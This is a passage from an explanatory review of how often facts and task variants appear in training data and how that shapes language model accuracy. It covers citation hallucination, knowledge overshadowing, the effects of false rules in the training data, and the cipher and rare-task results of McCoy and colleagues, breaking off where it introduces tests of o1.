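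Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors evaluated it independently. The service agreed with human reviewers on 94% of 301 ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that it failed to confirm, and each of those references contained at least one factual error.

The formula is

quality = σ(α log<sub>10</sub> P + β log<sub>10</sub> S + γ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

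Here P is the number of weights in the model, and S is the number of OpenAlex works on the topic, a proxy for its training frequency. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The coefficients α and β determine how strongly quality depends on size and frequency, and γ sets the baseline. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token. These models have 1 billion to 405 billion weights and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The best fit has α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, values that make sense only if P is in billions. The formula then predicts the following quality scores:

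| Model size | Topic with 10,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.62 | 0.81 |

With these coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves its references as much as making the topic about 1,600 times more common. This comparison may understate the effect of frequency, because OpenAlex counts are a noisy substitute for counts in the training text, and noise in a measure usually weakens its apparent effect.

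The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. A linear function of log size and log frequency explains 57%, so the data provide only modest support for the S-shape. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with extended reasoning switched off, had 0.05.

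Smith and colleagues also report that the variance explained rises to 74–94% within individual model families. Those figures come from fitting each model's average quality against its size, with only three to six models per family. Averaging over topics removes much of the variation to be explained, and a line through three points often fits well by chance. The higher percentages are therefore not evidence that the formula with both variables works better within a family.

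The link with frequency also appears outside the 16 dense models. In 37 of the 38 models, quality was higher on topics with more works, and the median rank correlation was 0.55. The exception was Grok 3, whose correlation was about zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro also showed almost no correlation, probably because it did well on most topics, but it scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both numbers are far beyond the sizes they tested.

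Extended reasoning did not reliably help. Switching it on raised quality from 0.05 to 0.11 for Qwen3 8B, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.17 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.29 to 0.21 for Qwen3 32B. The comparison is imperfect because the two modes used different sampling settings. Still, the result is plausible, since a model cannot work out who wrote a paper step by step, as it can when counting the letters in a word.

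### The signal-to-noise account

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by comparing recall to detecting a signal in noise. In their account, a network represents each concept as a direction in an N-dimensional space. It stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap (this is called superposition), and the overlapping concepts interfere when the network retrieves one of them. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A larger network therefore has less noise, and a concept that occurs more often in training has a stronger signal. The network recalls a concept if its signal exceeds the noise.

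To turn this into a formula, they assume three power laws. A fact with frequency f has a signal of strength f<sup>b</sup>. A model with P weights has a number of dimensions for facts proportional to P<sup>c</sup>. And the k-th most common fact about a topic with S works has a frequency proportional to S<sup>d</sup>k<sup>−a</sup>, which applies Zipf's law to facts. Leaving out constants, the model recalls the k-th fact if

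(S<sup>d</sup>k<sup>−a</sup>)<sup>b</sup> > 1/√N, which means that k < S<sup>d/a</sup> × P<sup>c/(2ab)</sup>.

The number of facts the model recalls is then a power of S times a power of P, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of log S and log P, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues pass this sum through a sigmoid because quality must stay between 0 and 1.

They acknowledge that the theory motivates the sigmoid but does not imply it. They also cannot test the three power laws separately, because the fit determines only combinations of the exponents. The value 1/√N describes the overlap between two concepts, but the total interference also depends on how many other concepts compete and how strong they are. S counts works, so a high value can mean that the same facts recur often or that the topic has more distinct facts.

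If the account is right, larger models should recall more obscure papers. Among the references that SourceVerify confirmed, the median number of citations fell from 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B to 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and it tended to fall as model size increased across ten dense models. This fits the account, but it would also fit almost any theory in which both repetition and size help memory.

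### What the wrong answers look like

A model that cannot recall a reference may repeat a familiar one. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine political science references cited the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These small models seem to fill in a template with common titles and surnames.

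When larger models get a reference wrong, they more often name a real paper with some incorrect details. SourceVerify fully verified 72% of the references from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and could not verify 13%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 30% and 42%. The remaining references were partly verified, often because the model had altered a detail of a real reference. Completely invented references still appear in published papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 false citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, which found that 66% were total fabrications.

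Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, found that language models named authors more accurately for highly cited papers. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. The error rate was the share of names across the real and generated lists that did not appear in both. It exceeded 98% in every model for papers with at most two citations. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt did not let the models say they didn't know, so these rates may overstate how often an assistant would volunteer false names.

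The ethnic mix of the invented surnames closely matched that of real authors. For example, Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented surnames and 16.2% of the real ones. These models therefore produced names in proportion to the literature as a whole rather than repeating one famous author's name, although they used a narrower range of names for some groups.

Wrong answers are more likely to be the same when a question has only a few plausible answers. Mallen and colleagues found that models often gave the most common answer to such questions, such as "red" for the colour of something. Giving the common answer can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, because that answer is often right. On questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high regardless of the subject's popularity, probably because the subject's name gave a clue.

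When a model's training text is public, researchers can check whether a false answer was already in it. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that about 72% of the non-existent software packages one model recommended appeared in training corpora. But when OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B invented meetings between historical figures, the two names seldom appeared in the same document. So only some of these errors repeat something in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduced a public tool for such checks, which finds word-for-word matches between the output of OLMo models and their full training data.

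### Frequency, difficulty and cause

Common facts differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, common numbers are often round, and a topic with many papers has more facts for a model to state. Any of these differences could raise accuracy even if repetition had no effect.

Some studies adjust for such differences statistically. Zhong and colleagues controlled for publication year, field, number of authors and title length, and each doubling of citations still reduced the odds of an error by 34–36%, so age is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to check whether rare questions are simply harder, and found that people did best on the rarest ones. But those people had the relevant text in front of them, so the rare facts could still be harder to memorise even though the questions weren't harder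 to understand.

A stronger control compares two statements of the same fact, so the fact's difficulty cannot explain any difference in the results. "A is the parent of B" and "B is the child of A" are equivalent, so a model that accepts one should accept the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tested OLMo models on such pairs. When A was common and B rare, the models recognised the version that began with A more readily. The preference reversed when B was common and A rare, and there was no significant difference when both were common.

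In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested questions that used different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. For ten open models, they counted how often each name occurred in the training data and how often the same person or thing occurred under any name. When questions used alternative names, accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used (partial correlations of 0.03 to 0.11, controlling for total frequency under all names) and with that total (0.07 to 0.15, controlling for the frequency of the name used). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that what a model learns under one name partly carries over to another.

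Proxies for training-data frequency seem to rank facts reasonably well. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in five training corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora, so a fact that is common in one is usually common in another. Zhong and colleagues found that papers with more citations generally appeared more often in two open corpora. Neither result shows how many times a commercial model was trained on a particular fact.

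Recent studies of OLMo models use the published training data instead of proxies for it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one OLMo model through six stages of training and found that the link between a fact's frequency and correct recall appeared early and grew stronger. *LUMOS* (2026) searched the entire pretraining text of OLMo 2 for exact matches, so it could compare common entities with ones that occur exactly once. Even exact counts can only show a correlation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes no causal claims about exposure because retraining models for comparison would cost too much.

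Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a public web corpus. They then deleted every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few. This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers, although the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Because the experiment removed all the relevant documents at once, it does not show how much accuracy changes between 10 and 100 relevant documents, for example.

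### Looking up rare facts

A model that fails to state a fact may still have learned something about it. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four author lists for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. For papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after correction for guessing, although it could name almost none of the authors unaided. They conclude that most of the errors are failures to retrieve knowledge the model has. Some of this success may come from inference, since a model can choose researchers whose other work fits the title. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed well above chance.

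A more practical remedy is to search for a relevant document and add it to the prompt. Mallen and colleagues added a single paragraph from Wikipedia. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion weights that used search beat GPT-3 davinci-003 without search. Adding search to davinci-003 corrected its answers to 17% of all PopQA questions but turned right answers into wrong ones on another 10%. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the corrected cases and only 14% of the cases that became wrong. Most of the harm therefore came from poor search results, mainly on questions about popular subjects, which the model could already answer without search.

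One method used search only for questions about subjects below a popularity threshold. Its best version reached 46.5% accuracy on PopQA, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike.

When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy became higher on rare facts than on common ones, so the rare questions were not too hard once the models had the information. An ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy at every frequency, especially for rare facts, although it was slightly less likely to find them. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports a similar weakness in neural search systems, which can miss obscure entities because they too learned mainly from common ones. A rare fact can then be missing from both the model's memory and the search results.

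## Experiments that change how often something appears in training

A correlation between frequency and accuracy may have other causes, because common facts differ from rare ones in many ways. Experimenters can rule out most of these causes by controlling how often a fact appears in training. Kandpal and colleagues did this by deleting every document relevant to certain questions. Other researchers have varied the number of appearances more finely, and some have also varied how common a competing answer is.

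### Common associations that displace rare ones

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five open models from 2021 to 2023 on invented facts, such as the year in which a future event takes place. In each training set, one answer appeared in 10 to 100 times as many statements as another. The researchers then asked the models about the rarer statements from training. They call it "knowledge overshadowing" when a model gives the common answer instead.

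Their main measure is a relative rate. If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the questions where that answer is right and 45% of those where it is wrong, the relative rate is 45/90, or 50%. The table shows the rates for event dates.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
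| Phi-2 (2.8 billion weights) | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

The rate also rose with the ratio in tests on places, gender and negation. Llama-2-7B did worst on negation, where it had to distinguish questions about who is a renowned physicist from questions about who is not. Its rate on that test was 73% at a ratio of 10:1 and 83% at 100:1.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built similar training sets for *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. Each set contained one rare statement and between two and a hundred common ones. Errors on the rare statement increased with the number of common ones, even though its own training frequency stayed the same. To predict whether a model will get a fact right, we need to know how often the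 competing answer appears in training, as well as how often the fact does.

A model that had fully learned its training text could not make these errors, because the text includes the rare statement and its answer. The error rates measure how far the model's learning of the rare statement lags behind its learning of the common pattern. We would expect this lag from pooling, because learning a distinction that matters for one example in a hundred reduces the loss only slightly.

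### The log-linear law

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a formula for the relative rate R:

R = α log(P/P<sub>c</sub>),

where P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same number of percentage points. They report formulas of the same form for two other variables. L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the distinguishing detail, both in tokens, and S is the number of weights in the model. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the detail "singer" is one of seven tokens, so L is 7. One model completed this prompt with Kim Jong Un, apparently because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

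To fit the formulas, the researchers trained models with 160 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They changed one variable at a time, and kept P and L at 5 when not varying them. The fitted lines then predicted error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8.0%.

In the event-date results, Llama-2-7B's rate rose by 24.8 points between 10:1 and 100:1. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would put it at 56% for 25:1 and 63% for 50:1, but the observed rates were 50% and 59%. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because R would eventually exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues also derive a theoretical bound that falls as P and L rise, but it limits errors on the common statements, so it does not by itself imply errors on the rare one.

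The law's least secure claim is that larger models overshadow more. In the fine-tuning experiments, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-J updated their weights after every example, while the smaller Pythia and Phi-2 models updated theirs after every 16. The larger models therefore received about 16 times as many updates at the same learning rate. Within the Pythia family, size made little difference in the 2024 tests on random tokens. The average rate was 77% for the smallest model and 82% for one with 17 times as many weights.

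Models that give the common answer may still have stored something about the rare one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method that changes only how the model picks its words. It masks a word that the model seems to be neglecting, such as "African" in a question about famous African researchers in machine learning, and scores each candidate answer y by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word masked).

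A name scores zero if it is equally probable with and without "African", however famous the person is, so the subtraction largely removes the prior. On questions about event dates, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 41% to 65%. Asking the model to reason step by step instead gave 40%.

### A false rule that outnumbers the true one

In the overshadowing experiments, each question had one answer in the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, instead studied text that contradicts itself. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, some with correct solutions and others with false ones. In the coherent condition, the false solutions to each type of problem all followed one wrong rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The test compared the probabilities each model assigned to the true and false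 solutions of a problem.

With equal numbers of true and false solutions, a model with 3.5 million weights preferred the false one in 53% of pairs. Its preference grew quickly as the false rule became more common:

| True : false solutions in training | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 : 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 : 70 | 85.3% |
| 20 : 80 | 90.4% |

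These figures are shares of problems, not probabilities. A model that matched the 40:60 proportions exactly would give the false solution a probability of 60%, making it the more probable solution in every pair. A modest majority in the training text can therefore determine nearly all of a model's answers if the model always chooses the more probable one.

Random errors have a much weaker effect. When each false solution contained its own random mistake, the same model preferred the true solution in 79.5% of pairs when true and false solutions were equally common, and in 60% even when false solutions outnumbered true ones by nine to one. Much of this is because the false solutions are split among many different errors. If half of the solutions are true and the rest are spread evenly over ten errors, a model that matches these proportions gives the true solution a probability of 50% and each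 error 5%. If only 20% are true, it gives the true solution 20% and each error 8%, so the true solution is still more likely than any single error, even though the model has no preference for truth.

To remove this advantage, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the errors that the problem generator could produce. In a model with 86 million weights trained on equal numbers of true and false solutions, the true solution then had 59% of the total probability, compared with the 50% expected from the counts. Smaller models did not favor the true solution on the same text. For coherent errors, the true solution's share stayed close to 50% at every model size once Krestnikov matched the solutions for length. Results were similar in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, where the true solution's share was 55–57% for random errors and 49–51% for coherent ones.

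The training objective seems to favour true solutions slightly over unpredictable errors, for reasons that are still unclear. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed this preference to true rules being easier to compress. In the revised version, Krestnikov no longer claims to have demonstrated this mechanism, because two experiments designed to show it had mostly measured how probability was divided among errors. One corruption that followed a single rule, altering only the first multiplication in a solution, also lost some probability to the truth, so consistency alone may not determine the outcome.

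The familiar answer to a riddle resembles a coherent rule more than a random error, because every page that includes the riddle gives the same solution. A model can learn a rare correct answer when the wrong answers in its training data vary, but this is much harder when most examples agree on the same wrong answer.

### Making one form of a sentence more common

English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" but not "She donated the library the books", although the second pattern is normal with "gave". Linguists have proposed that people learn this by statistical preemption, in which repeatedly hearing the usual form where the other would also have worked makes the other seem wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested this by changing how often each form appeared in the training data of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with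 124 million weights.

The researchers measured the surprise of each form in bits per word, where a word's surprise is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability the model assigns to it. Before fine-tuning, the unusual form was about 0.9 bits per word more surprising than the usual one for ten target verbs. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 sentences per condition, repeating each condition with five random seeds.

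| Fine-tuning data | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form made three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms made equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form made three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Ten control verbs with balanced data | +0.03 |

Tripling the frequency of the usual form had two and a half times the effect of tripling that of the unusual one. If only the ratio of the two forms mattered, both changes would shift the log-odds by the same amount, log<sub>2</sub> 3 or about 1.6 bits, in opposite directions. Preemption theory predicts this kind of asymmetry, because in that theory an established form suppresses competing forms.

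Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry has other possible explanations. The usual forms were already far more common in GPT-2's pretraining data, so tripling them reinforced an existing preference, while tripling the unusual forms worked against it. That would still be an effect of frequency, but over the whole of training. Changing one verb may also affect others with similar meanings, although verbs outside the target set showed no systematic change.

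Making the forms equally frequent reduced the gap more than tripling the unusual form did, which is also odd. The ratio between the forms would explain this by itself only if the usual form was originally more than three times as common as the unusual one, which seems high for verbs chosen because their preference was moderate. The experiment is good evidence that changing the frequencies changes the model's preferences, but weaker evidence that preemption is the mechanism.

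### New facts that leak into other answers

How much a training example changes a model depends on more than its frequency. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model learns one strange new text. According to one of their 1,320 texts, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

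Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". The researchers inserted a text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples each. They then measured how much more probable its keyword had become after unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. They call this effect priming, but unlike in-context priming, it comes from a lasting change to the weights. The pattern was much weaker when they placed the text in the prompt instead.

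The best predictor of the leak was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its new context before learning the text. Texts in which this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 leaked into other answers, while texts with higher probabilities leaked very little. The relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models from 2023 and 2024, and among texts that shared a keyword. Those texts had the same test prompts and the same starting probabilities on them, so the leak depended on how surprising the keyword was in its context, not just on how rare the word was.

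The relationship appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. A few recent, surprising examples can therefore change answers based on far more training text. This makes the number of times a text appears an incomplete measure of its influence, especially when it appears late in training.

Sun and colleagues tested two remedies:

- **Rewriting the text.** They added intermediate statements that led up to the surprising claim, which made the keyword more probable when it came. For the 48 texts that had leaked most, this reduced the leak by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Choosing the worst cases may exaggerate the improvement, but in PaLM 2 it beat two other ways of expanding the text.
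- **Discarding the largest weight changes.** They calculated the update from training as usual, then left out the largest 8% of the changes. In PaLM 2, the leak fell by a median of 96%, while the model still learned the text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

They do not know why the leak occurs or why the second remedy works. A natural explanation is that learning a surprising text requires a larger change in probability, which then spills over. In PaLM 2, the leak grew as the model learned the text, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

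### Repetition and singletons

Kalai and Vempala's bound links hallucination to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this link in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training simple models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of facts that appeared once from 0% to 100% by repeating some facts more than others.

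These were bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. After "drama", for example, the model can pick the year of any drama in its training text, and so combine parts of true statements into a false one. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate partly because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

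Miao and Kearns tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse. In language models fine-tuned on short biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and this result suggests that doing so can increase hallucination.

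However, the repetition teaches the model no new facts. It makes the model more likely to produce statements it has learned well and less likely to produce doubtful ones. Freely written text therefore becomes more reliable, but to answer a question about a rare person, the model still needs to have learned the rare fact.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 13 billion weights. The pretrained models in the studies by Zhang, Guo and Sun and their colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them was a reasoning model. The effects go in the same direction across model families and sizes, but these limits are reasons not to assume that current systems have the same error rates.

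Artificial training text probably exaggerates pooling, because in a random sequence the token that distinguishes the rare case is useful almost nowhere else. The overshadowing results fit this explanation, since Llama-2-7B's rate at a 10:1 ratio was 78.5% on random tokens and 46–73% on the four ordinary-language tasks.

In fine-tuning, unlike pretraining, the new examples come last, make up a large share of what the model is then learning, and compete with tendencies it already has. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a few examples can have an outsized effect under these conditions. Training from scratch avoids this problem, but the budget usually limits such experiments to a small model and a narrow range of text. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment comes closest to ordinary pretraining, but it tested the loss of facts rather than competition between answers.

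Findings on model size also appear to conflict. Larger models recall more rare facts in the counting studies, yet Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. Both could be true, since a larger model may store more rare facts and also learn common patterns more strongly. But the difference in the number of updates makes the overshadowing result doubtful, and no study here varied the ratio of competing answers in a frontier model's pretraining data.

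### Rebalancing the training data

If an imbalance causes errors, adding rare examples or removing common ones should reduce them, and in these experiments it partly did. Lowering the ratio from 100:1 to 10:1 reduced Llama-2-7B's relative error rate on event dates from 70.5% to 45.7%. Making the two verb forms equally frequent in GPT-2's fine-tuning data removed about half of the gap between them. Training on equal numbers of true and coherently false solutions kept Krestnikov's models from favoring the false rule, but they did not clearly favor the true one either.

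Rebalancing can also create new errors when the distinguishing detail is ambiguous. In the earlier example, a detail occurred in 4,000 common cases and 80 rare ones. A system trained on equal numbers of common and rare cases would give the rare output whenever the detail appeared, so it would get all 80 rare cases right but all 4,000 common ones wrong. If the detail determines the answer, as "Monday" does in the altered riddle, this trade-off doesn't arise, and extra examples should teach the model to use the detail.

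The larger difficulty is knowing which examples to add. Standard methods for unbalanced data give more weight to rare categories, which works when a system chooses from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that a text generator has no such list, and that nobody could identify every condition in a corpus that might overshadow another. A developer can add altered versions of the best-known riddles, but any common question can be altered in many ways. None of these experiments tested whether examples of some alterations would teach a model to handle others.

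## Common and rare versions of the same task

Comparing a common and a rare version of the same task holds difficulty roughly constant, which is hard to do in studies of common and rare facts. McCoy and colleagues made the best-known set of such comparisons in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to test their predictions about task, output and input probability. The peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All five models answered without extended reasoning, from prompts that described the task and usually gave an example. These models are well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the pattern of their errors now matters more than their exact scores.

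### Decoding a cipher

The coded sentence "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv" uses a shift of 2, so moving each letter back two places in the alphabet decodes it. In the first word, Y becomes W, g becomes e, and each n becomes l, which gives "Well". The whole message is "Well, if they don't come, so be it."

GPT-4 decoded it as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." This is wrong, but it partly resembles the correct answer. "Cake" has the right length and the right first and last letters, and "isn't" has the right ending. However, "cake" would be encoded as "ecmg", and the ciphertext has "eqog". GPT-4 decoded the same sentence perfectly when it was encoded with a shift of 13.

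McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 possible shifts on 100 sentences from an online news service. The most common shifts in the web corpus C4 are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because a shift of 2 is between 1 and 3, yet GPT-4 decoded only 2% of those sentences.

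Frequency explains only part of the results. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, perhaps because its training text contained a different mix of documents. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, although its accuracy still jumped at 13.

### Other rare tasks

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five pairs of tasks. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". McCoy and colleagues invented "Boar Etruscan", which adds "uv" instead.

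| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Translate English into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate English into Boar Etruscan | 13% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

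Some of these pairs are better matched than others. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so a model could have memorized many of the answers without learning to do the calculation. Picking out second letters may also be harder than picking out first letters, no matter how often a model has seen either task.

The sorting test includes numerical sorting as a control. The phrase "alphabetical order" appears in C4 about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", but "descending order" appears only about 1.5 times as often as "ascending order". GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Reversing an order is therefore not especially hard in itself, and the accuracy gap appeared only where the difference in frequency was large.

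Pig Latin provides an even closer comparison, because people disagree about how to translate words that begin with a vowel. "And" may become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these endings in the Pile, respectively, and none of a fifth, "andsay". GPT-4's accuracy at translating into Pig Latin tended to be lower for rarer versions, falling from 42% to 23%, although the versions differ by a single letter in a minority of words. Frequency had no significant effect when GPT-4 translated back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

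Changing a convention can also turn a common task into a rare one. Python numbers list items from 0, and Wu and colleagues (2023) asked language models to predict what programs would do if the numbering started at 1. McCoy and colleagues report that the models reliably did worse on such altered versions than on the usual ones.

Arithmetic in base 9 is another altered convention. To add 45 and 36, we first add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two units, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 82. In base 10, the familiar answer is 81. If the familiar pattern causes the errors, they should be more uniform in base 9 than with a shift of 2, which has no such familiar wrong answer. Lower accuracy alone is weaker evidence, because people are also slower and less reliable with conventions they have rarely practised.

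### When the correct answer is an unlikely sentence

McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of output probability by keeping the task the same and varying the message. They used the ordinary news sentences, versions with some words replaced by improbable ones, and shuffled versions that made no sense. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but 13% of the shuffled ones. Less probable text also lowered its accuracy from 97% to 53% at reversing the order of the words in a list, and from 83% to 28% at translating Pig Latin into English.

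These scores count a sentence as wrong if it contains any error, which magnifies small differences in accuracy per word. If errors in a ten-word sentence were independent, an accuracy of 93.5% per word would give 51% of sentences correct, and 81.5% per word would give 13%. GPT-4 could therefore decode most words in both sets and still show a gap this large. People also rarely need to decode shuffled sentences, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about everyday use.

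In a more realistic test, researchers changed one word in an ordinary sentence and encoded the result with a shift of 13. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In this cipher, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so the last letter shows which word is correct, but GPT-4 decoded "bjy" as "own". In other sentences it replaced "chanted" with "changed", "otters" with "others", and "a very beige responsibility" with "a very big responsibility". On these sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the more probable version more often than the correct one. Substituting a more probable word is helpful when the original contains a typing error, but it is a serious fault when the task is to decode the text exactly.

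The drift was much greater for rare shifts. With a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers were an average of 68.4 single-letter changes away from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13. Some of the answers for the shift of 10 were famous lines, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Bayes' rule predicts this, because the prior determines the answer if the model learns almost nothing from the coded text.

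However, the prior cannot explain every error. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but the instructions had just mentioned ciphers and decoding, so the substitution looks like in-context priming.

Counting gave similar results with less room for argument about meaning. GPT-4 was more likely to count the items in a list correctly when the total was a common number, such as 30, than a less common one, such as 29. For lists of words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the number's frequency in C4 and 0.70 with the number's size.

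### Unlikely inputs matter less

Encoding and decoding are the same operation in a cipher with a shift of 13, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and encoded only 21% of them. The main difference is that decoding produces English, while encoding produces strings such as "Jryy, vg jnf". Reversing a list of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was an ordinary sentence and 86% when the input was one. Improbable outputs therefore seem to cause more errors than improbable inputs.

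The effect of rare inputs varied by task. GPT-4's encoding accuracy fell from 21% for ordinary sentences to 11% for shuffled ones, but the probability of the input had no significant effect on GPT-4's reversal, Pig Latin or acronym scores. In counting tasks, the effects were mostly small and went in both directions. The one large effect was on birthdays, which a model has to memorize. GPT-4 was 99% accurate for the most frequently mentioned people and 23% accurate for the least frequently mentioned.

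### What training for reasoning changed

GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to decode step by step, but it still did better on shifts of 13 and on probable sentences. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, to see whether training for reasoning would remove these differences.

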